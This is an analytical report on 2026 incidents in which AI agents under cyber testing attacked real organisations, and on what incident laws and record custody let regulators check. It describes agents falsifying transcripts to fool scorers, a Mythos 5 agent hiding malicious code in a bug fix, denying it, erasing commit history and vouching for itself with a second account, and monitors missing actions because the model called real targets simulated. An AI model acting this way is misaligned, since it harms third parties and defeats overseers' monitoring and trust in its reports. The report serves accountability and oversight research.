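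OpenAI's technical report gives a different impression of the falsified entries. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. These statements could both be true if the monitors use a separate log. The investigators guessed, though, that a scorer checking the agents' methods would have used transcripts like theirs. They could not ask about the discrepancy because they had not seen OpenAI's report. It should still be resolved, because OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident relies heavily on monitors that read what agents write and do.

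### What the investigation left out

The agreed terms did not allow the investigators to examine the warnings in May, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or whether agents had attacked other targets for unrelated reasons. The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, so the investigators could not test the company's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

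Two of the missed warnings, on 27 June and 5 July, fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered how OpenAI's staff responded to them. Everything the public knows about that response therefore comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI told the investigators that it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The end date is well supported, since Hugging Face also reports cutting off access on 13 July and the transcripts match. The start date is harder to defend because, by OpenAI's account, agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May and used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face that same day. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but the terms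 did not let the investigators look for any.

The investigation also did not provide an independent forensic examination of the break-in itself, which noze had found missing in July. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist OpenAI's lawyers, much as Cruise had hired the firm that investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings. METR and Redwood had no agreed role in that review.

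## Incidents in Anthropic's and the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs (single attempts by a model at a test task) in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. On 30 July it published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

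The cybersecurity firm Irregular had provided the test environments. Each test required the model to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a flag, and the instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that neither company had known about the access, but it did not explain which of them should have closed the connection. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, OpenAI disclosed that a similar fault in an Irregular test had let GPT-5.6 Sol exploit a real website. This supports Anthropic's account, although Anthropic and OpenAI may both have learned the details from Irregular.

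Anthropic began its search on Thursday 23 July and halted its cyber tests the same day. It identified the three incidents on the Friday and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on the Monday. It found a fourth incident in August.

| Model | What it did | Who else may hold a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and downloaded user data | The company |
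| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it | PyPI and the owners of the 15 systems |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The company and its cloud provider |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's details | The machine's owner |

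### Records that nobody had read

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, although the company that Opus 4.7 attacked had clues in its own user list. The model found accounts there with names like "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for "capture the flag", the type of test), which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

A checker who asked for victims' reports of break-ins would therefore have found none to compare with Anthropic's list. Some of the victims' logs may also have expired, since the earliest of the three incidents happened in April.

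In the same post, Anthropic also made a broader claim than its evidence supported. It wrote in its closing comparison with OpenAI that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity". This may well be true, but Anthropic had not yet heard from one of the three organisations.

PyPI's automated security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, which they could do without knowing who had uploaded it. PyPI's records can also be used to check parts of Anthropic's account. On 9 September Anthropic wrote that the package had been online for about 90 minutes, and the next day it corrected this to less than an hour. PyPI's upload and removal times would show which figure is right.

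### Why the first search missed an incident

The figure of 141,006 covered only the runs that Anthropic had identified as possibly having internet access. To disclose the incidents quickly, the company had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the missing set only when preparing for METR's review, and it included a break-in from January 2026. Because this incident was not among the original 141,006 runs, neither reading them more carefully nor sampling them at random would have exposed it.

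In the January run, the model accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into a stranger's machine, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

Nobody noticed the incidents for months because of a gap in Anthropic's monitoring. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company conceded that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those in other firms' environments. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it only used software to review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

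After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out milder ones.

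Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan. Using Claude as the reviewer is also risky. When Anthropic ran one of its Claude-based monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The wider search used a different set-up, so it may not share this weakness, but a reviewer of the search should check whether it does.

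### What Anthropic added after July

By 31 August, nine days before it formally withdrew its July explanation, Anthropic had stopped describing the incidents as mainly an operational failure. In July it had written that Opus 4.7 took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September it added that the model had deleted a user's account and downloaded chat histories. The July description was correct but omitted facts that mattered to the people whose data the company held. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic knew in July about the deletion.

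The July post had also presented it as reassuring that the research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was a real company. Anthropic later replayed the run from that point many times, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The original run may therefore have been lucky, which nobody could have learned from the transcript alone.

Casar had complained that no outsider could evaluate Anthropic's assurance about its commercial safeguards. Replays and tests also produced the first figures behind that assurance. The filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each of the three transcripts from July, and a single flag is enough to end a session. A separate safeguard in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of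 the research model's. In these tests, which Anthropic ran on its own products, the assurance held for the filters but not for every safeguard.

Outsiders can at least read the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic promised on 30 July to release it within a week, but released it with its September assessment.

### The terms of METR's review

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives it much more freedom to investigate than OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues in August. METR has an initial term of eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, while Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. METR may read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The review covers all four incidents, and Anthropic wrote in July that it was also discussing letting METR run the models involved.

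These terms come from Anthropic's own summary, which does not mention who can redact METR's findings. METR had not yet carried out the review when Anthropic published its September assessment, so the conclusions in that assessment were Anthropic's alone. But the prospect of a review had already helped, since Anthropic found the January incident by preparing for the review.

METR's access may be most valuable for the transcripts that Anthropic's scans did not flag. METR could review a random sample of them to estimate how much the scans missed. Anthropic's rediscovery of its four known incidents cannot show this. The sample would have to concentrate on cyber tests, where break-ins are most likely.

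### The UK institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests the most capable AI models under voluntary agreements with companies. In late July 2026 it was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks. Anthropic had made the model that caused most of the trouble, but AISI ran the test, so the operator was, unusually, a government body, and its account needs checking too.

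According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. The data was travelling through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions against real people or organisations in ten of them.

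In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real software project on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) takes the details from AISI's technical report. The agent had searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and found a project whose name matched a keyword from the test. It hid the malicious code inside a working bug fix. When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the history of its changes to erase the evidence, and used a second account to vouch for its work. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

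In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, unlike in Anthropic's, outsiders noticed the attack while it was happening. They could not have known that the account belonged to an AI agent in a British government test, so their warning never reached the people who could switch it off.

GitHub's records are the obvious check on AISI's account. AISI reports that GitHub confirmed breaches of its terms of service, and that AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind. A later reviewer would therefore need GitHub's internal records or a copy of the material made before its removal, particularly since the agent had already rewritten part of the visible history.

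AISI acknowledged its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access without building a real-time monitor, and had not reconsidered that risk quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended limits. AISI also never told the agents to leave real people alone.

Other parts of the report are more flattering than the facts behind them. AISI described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and wrote that it had found the behaviour through its own procedures. This is true, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert, and the alert came from general network monitoring rather than anything designed for the test. AISI also reported those facts. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, a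 critical commentary, still describes the incident as less concerning than OpenAI's in some ways, partly because AISI caught it faster.

AISI's statement that it found no evidence of real-world harm is harder to check. It depends on the people who received the agents' files, at least one of whom ran the code in an isolated environment. AISI wrote that it had contacted the affected parties, but its evidence can cover only what the recipients it identified noticed.

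Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The Hacker News rightly warns that these are counts, not rates, but the rates can be calculated from AISI's figures. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). Even these rates are a poor basis for comparing the models. The faulty instructions affected only some runs, and one bad run could lead to others because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

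AISI then looked for incidents it might have missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts, containing close to four million messages. The scan was sensible, but it has the same weakness as Anthropic's search, because the operator chose the transcripts and the method. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, and in August the two were still working out its scope.

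### Two accounts of the cause

AISI and Anthropic had opposite interests in explaining the incident. If the model was at fault, AISI's test looked better, and if the test was at fault, Anthropic's model did. This makes admissions against interest especially useful. (The opposition was not complete, because AISI depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access to its models.)

In their first statements, AISI and Anthropic largely avoided blaming the model. AISI mostly described how the test had contributed, although it noted that agents had sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. In its technical report, quoted by Willison, AISI was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic responded that the incident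 showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test AI agents safely.

On 23 October both organisations published analyses of the model's behaviour. Kumari calls them a joint review in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, but AISI (2026) states that Anthropic did its analysis independently. A joint review would count as only one source. Even if the analyses were independent, both covered the same incident from AISI's test, so their agreement about the model's motives does not show that AISI's records were complete.

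AISI's researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how they gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether attacking would cause harm. When they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall. The model wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. One would expect an honest but confused reasoner to make some mistakes of both kinds.

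*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express describes the model as agreeing that an attack would be harmful and then carrying it out. The paper's wording is more cautious, since the answers and the attacks could come from separate replays of the same situation. That is still evidence of inconsistency, but it is weaker than evidence that the model admitted the harm and attacked moments later.

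Anthropic's analysis also found that Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly. Kumari reports that the model began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, against 0–13% for three other models. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but this kind of replay skews the other models' results in a direction that is hard to predict, because they have to continue from actions that Mythos 5 took. Anthropic had given a similar warning about its own replays in September.

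Both organisations concluded that the model's conduct was a real failure and that its claims about simulated targets did not excuse it. Anthropic's agreement is more persuasive because it was admitting a fault in its own product. AISI did not blame Anthropic alone, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other developers' models.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but if the models behave better because they recognise a test, their results are little guide to what they would do elsewhere.

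Anthropic had already published evidence for the training explanation in September. Before releasing Mythos 5, it had dropped some training tasks designed to teach models to accept that a task is impossible, partly because it feared they were making the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more tasks of this kind had a median score for biased reasoning of 2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4 for the released model. AISI could not have found this itself, because only the developer has the training records and can train a second version.

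But awareness of being tested could still explain the improvement, because Anthropic measured the improvement in simulations, where a model that suspects a test is right. Anthropic also found that in its simulated hacking tests, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had written that the environment was fake. A model that thinks its targets are fake may therefore attack more freely, while one that thinks someone is grading its conduct may hold back. More replays of the same kind are unlikely to settle this. Comparing the models' behavior in ordinary use, where they have less reason to suspect a test, would give better evidence, but the developer holds most of those records.

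### Meta's disclosure

Meta has disclosed a similar incident involving its model Muse Spark, which Kumari lists among the cases that exposed weak test environments and access controls. Outsiders can check more of a disclosure if it identifies a third party with its own records, as PyPI has for Anthropic's malicious package and GitHub has for AISI's fake accounts. With the third party's name and a date, a checker could compare Muse Spark's reported actions with that party's logs, and ask the party whether it had noticed anything and when Meta told it. The checker would still need Meta's transcripts to verify its explanation of the model's behaviour or whether it had found every incident.

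## What AI incident laws let regulators obtain and check

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI largely decided how much evidence of the 2026 incidents outsiders could see. Few regulators have the power to demand the rest. Three US states have passed laws that make AI developers report some incidents, but these laws do little to help the states check the reports. The European Commission can demand documents and test the models itself.

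The state laws are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. They apply only to developers of the largest models, those that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. California enacted its law in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Only California's law is in force now, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

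In the EU, the reporting duty comes from the AI Act, and the details come from a Code of Practice that developers can sign.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents | The same | The same | Serious incidents |
| How soon | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What the report contains | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a short description | The same | The same | Timeline, harm, affected parties, chain of events, the model's role, corrective action and root cause |
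| Records to keep | Unredacted versions of published safety documents, for 5 years | The same | The same, plus audit reports | Incident documentation, for at least 5 years |
| Penalty for false statements | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The same as New York | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission |
| Power to demand evidence | None in the Act | None in the Act, but the regulator can add reporting rules | None in the Act, but a private auditor gets access | The Commission can demand documents and test the model |

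In all three states, the developer must also report an incident to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### What counts as an incident

The state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It is any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
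- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

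Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that it did. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide this. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, because the attack caused limited losses and no injuries, far short of mass casualties.

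Evidence of deception has grown since then. The METR and Redwood investigators found that agents had falsified some transcripts, apparently to fool the automated scorer. If the scorer counts as part of OpenAI's monitoring, the agents probably used deceptive techniques against their developer. But this does little to show a higher risk of catastrophe, so Arnold and Llerena's doubt still applies.

The clause also covers only deception of the developer, so it would not cover the lies the Mythos 5 agent told people outside Anthropic on GitHub during AISI's test.

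A more basic problem is that the developer decides whether an incident qualifies. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. Illinois's 72-hour period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and New York's rule is similar. A regulator that wanted to challenge the developer's judgment would need the developer's records, but may not know there is anything to ask about. Arnold and Llerena argue that this approach is backwards, because developers need the information a report is meant to produce before they can tell whether an incident meets the definition. They would require developers to report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or that reveal a failure of safety or security.

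All three states' laws have the same gap, and other states may copy it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard.

### What a state receives

Regulators may learn little even from a report of an incident that clearly qualifies. A developer could report the Hugging Face attack by giving the date, stating which part of the definition applied, and saying that models under test had broken into another company's servers. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would leave open, including how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to notice the attack, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to report the warning signs its staff saw in May and June.

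The three laws also do not expressly require a developer to correct an explanation that turns out to be wrong, as Microsoft's did in 2023. Under all three, a developer that learns more after filing its report "may file an amended report".

The rules on false statements are stronger, at least on paper. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. "Misleading" is broad enough to cover a half-truth such as Cruise's statement that its car stopped immediately. But the rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect a developer that honestly misunderstood why its model acted as it did. The rules may not cover a false account of an incident unrelated to catastrophic risk. The fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller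 company with a frontier model has to report incidents but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

A state needs evidence to prove that a report is false, but the laws let developers delete transcripts and logs whenever they like, unless another law or a lawsuit requires them to be kept. The laws' general retention rule applies to safety documents published with redactions, and requires the developer to keep the full text for five years. The laws also give officials no new power to demand records or inspect a developer's systems. State attorneys general generally have investigative powers under other laws, and can demand documents through the courts once they sue, but the logs may no longer exist by then.

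New York could require more information without passing another law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules to implement the Act. The office may consider extra reporting requirements, and the Act mentions information from after a critical safety incident. The office could therefore require a detailed timeline, or perhaps the transcripts.

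Each of the states must also set up a way for the public to report incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face could send in its own account and logs. But officials only have to review developers' reports and can ignore the public's. California and Illinois also protect certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. These employees may be the best source on an incident that a developer decided not to report, because they can know about it even if it left no trace outside the company.

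Journalists will find these reports harder to obtain than Cruise's email to California's DMV, because all three AI laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. The public will get only anonymised, combined figures once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since a detailed report could show other attackers how to repeat a break-in, but it also prevents anyone outside government from comparing what a developer told the state with what it told the press.

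### Illinois's auditors

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents.

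The audit covers the section of the Act on safety frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor can still examine incidents indirectly, because the developer must explain in its framework how it identifies and responds to them, and must follow that framework. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to search for incidents that the developer failed to report. This may be an oversight, because the Act lets developers follow a federal law instead of the Illinois one only if the federal law requires an audit of incident reporting as well.

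The auditor may also leave with few records, because the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets and security. The state receives a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and if it asks the developer for access, the developer may still redact the report. But the auditor must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, which would help officials notice if it had never seen a transcript.

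Under the Illinois Act, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, as in Gujarat before the reform. The Act bans financial ties between the company and the auditor, and payments that depend on the audit's result, but the auditor still relies on the company for next year's contract. The Act also has no equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks.

### The EU's duties and powers

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires developers of these models to assess and reduce risks, document safety tests and report serious incidents, according to a summary by KultureGeek, a French technology site.

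According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, developers that sign the Code of Practice must report an incident within 2 to 15 days and send updates every four weeks until it is resolved. They must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

Signatories also have to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. The Institute's survey of the companies, which predates the 2026 incidents, found no framework published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents.

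Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can require a developer to produce documents and any other information needed to show compliance. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

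Regulators' power to ask questions is especially useful against omissions. A developer can leave a fact out of a report without writing anything false, but avoiding that fact when asked about it directly is much harder, as the Cruise case showed.

An evaluation would let the Commission produce its own results on how a model behaves in a new test. The Commission would still need OpenAI's logs to find out what OpenAI's agents did in July.

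### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, officials said on 31 July, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At the end of August the AI Office used its new powers for the first time, sending developers questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

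The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. She said the companies did report incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason she gave was that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

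Virkkunen's remarks are consistent with what officials said in July. The officials were talking about the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed, while she was talking about all the incidents known by November, including some at other companies. But her remarks show that the reporting duty had not given the Commission a complete list.

The companies' answers will still be their own accounts, but the Commission can check them against incidents that outsiders discovered. For example, if the Commission's questions cover the messages that OpenAI's agents left on public wikis and OpenAI's answer omits them, the Commission will know that the answer is incomplete.

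KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, or in January if the decision was delayed. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced formal proceedings or found that either company broke the law, although some news reports called the October requests an investigation.

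### Whether the AI Act covers a test that went wrong

The companies may argue that the Act does not apply. It generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think it does not cover models still being tested.

A Commission official read the rules differently in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could also amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

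The official's reading would protect the public from the tests that matter most, but it is awkward as law because a developer could not know whether the rules covered a test until the test had gone wrong. The risk-assessment argument avoids this problem because it concerns what the developer should have done before the test. It still depends on whether Article 55 covers a model that nobody outside the company can use.

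The exemption fits some of the models better than others. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on an internal model that the company never intended to release, so OpenAI can reasonably argue that this model was research. That argument would be much weaker for a model that European customers could already use when it attacked someone. If the exemption covered every model, the Commission could also lose its basis for demanding records of these incidents, because it can request information only to check compliance with duties that apply.

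### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover more incidents than the state laws do. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, with four cosponsors from both parties.

The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer.

| Developer | Duties |
|---|---|
| Any that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, and incident reports within 72 hours |
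| Large ($50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years) | The same, plus a published safety framework, registration and an annual independent audit |
| Very large ($5 billion and $10 billion, or about five companies) | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The bill would require developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer and loss of control, even if no harm resulted. A model that breaks out of its test environment has arguably escaped its developer's control, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack.

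But the reports would contain as little information as those the states require. The bill requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, and leaves any other contents to future regulations. It gives the government no power to demand documents, so the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one used only inside the company, but could not make the developer hand over the logs needed to check whether the risk was real. The licensed verifiers would have to refer such risks to the government within 72 hours. Officials would depend on the verifiers for evidence about the five or so largest companies, and on the developers themselves for evidence about other companies.

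The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois. That would close the definition's largest gap, but New York would probably no longer be able to require more evidence through regulation.

### The case for lighter duties

The Frontier Model Forum argues that a broad duty to report would send regulators so many minor incidents that the serious ones would be harder to find. It also argues that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things, making their figures impossible to compare. The Forum would keep the sharing of near misses voluntary, and warns that companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report.

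The worry about the volume of reports is reasonable, because a state office with a few staff could not investigate every test that an AI agent tries to cheat on. Developers could report minor incidents in batches, which would reduce the burden without keeping the incidents secret. Arnold and Llerena support such periodic reports, and would let companies send a brief notice during an emergency and the details later.

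Voluntary sharing is a poor substitute if the aim is to inform regulators. The Forum's scheme has so far operated among its member companies, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. OpenAI's early warnings were the kind of near misses that the Forum would leave to such a scheme. Arnold and Llerena point out that a voluntary system also brings more scrutiny to companies that disclose incidents than to those that don't.

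A separate argument for starting small is that early rules can gather the evidence later regulation will need. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach this way, as starting with structured transparency without freezing a valuable technology. This is sensible when the technology changes so quickly, but it works only if the early rules produce useful evidence, and California's may not have required a report on the most important AI incident of 2026.

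### Which regulators can look behind the operator's account

California will receive only the developer's account, unless a victim or an employee comes forward. So will New York, until its new office makes stronger rules. Illinois adds an auditor who can see the underlying records, but the state gets a redacted report. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar arrangement for the largest companies, with private verifiers seeing more than the government.

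Regulators could still compare the accounts they receive, as California's DMV and NHTSA did after the Cruise crash. From January, one incident could lead to reports to three states and the EU, written at different times for different readers. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", but the California and Illinois laws mention sharing only with the federal government and officials within the state. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so an exchange with US regulators is at least possible.

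Of these regulators, only the Commission has express powers under its AI law to obtain the operator's documents and run its own tests. But it gets the documents only after asking the operator for them. OpenAI and Anthropic sent their latest replies more than four months after Hugging Face stopped the attack. Each company had held any log it included until then, so the Commission would need other evidence, such as Hugging Face's records, to tell whether anyone had changed the log.

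## How outside custody of AI incident records could work

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the full record of what they had done. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he wanted the whole research community to be able to study them. TechSpot reports that he asked because researchers would otherwise have to rely on a company's summary. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, also called for a detailed transcript.

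OpenAI offered a report instead. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the 37 pages from OpenAI and 91 pages from the METR and Redwood investigators that followed in August.

OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation after the incident, when it already held the evidence. A custody arrangement would settle such terms before an incident. It has to specify which records the developer keeps and for how long, who holds them, under what conditions they can be opened, and who may publish their contents.

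### Which records to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools in order to tell apart the possible causes of an incident. An agent may fail because of how the developer built it, because of the situation it was in, or because it misunderstood or mishandled the task. The paper gives the example of xAI's Grok chatbot, which in May 2025 began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The cause was a change to the chatbot's standing instructions, which nobody could have found by reading the conversations alone.

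| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Transcripts, with the written reasoning and a time for every action | What the agent did, in what order, and what reasons it gave |
| The exact model version | Whether the behaviour recurs when investigators rerun the model |
| Instructions, and the software connecting the model to its tools | What the developer asked for, and what the agent could reach |
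| Network and access logs | Which outside systems the agent contacted, and whether its transcript is accurate |
| Alerts, including those that staff dismissed | When the developer could first have noticed |
| Staff messages and decisions | Who knew, and why they let a test continue |
| Training records | Whether training encouraged the behaviour |

Exact times matter in incident records. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to reconstruct when each action happened. They had 20 exact times from OpenAI to check their method against.

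Researchers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose recording eight things about every action, including what the agent proposed to do, which safeguards checked it, whether a person approved it, what actually ran and what changed as a result. They leave out the reasoning because its form varies between models, it may expose private information or trade secrets, and some model providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

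For incidents, the case for keeping the agents' written reasoning is stronger. The METR and Redwood investigators could not have learned from the agents' commands alone that most agents gave more weight to the scorer than to the test's solutions. Written reasoning can also mislead, but investigators can allow for that only if the record exists. Worries about secrecy are a reason to seal the reasoning separately from the other records.

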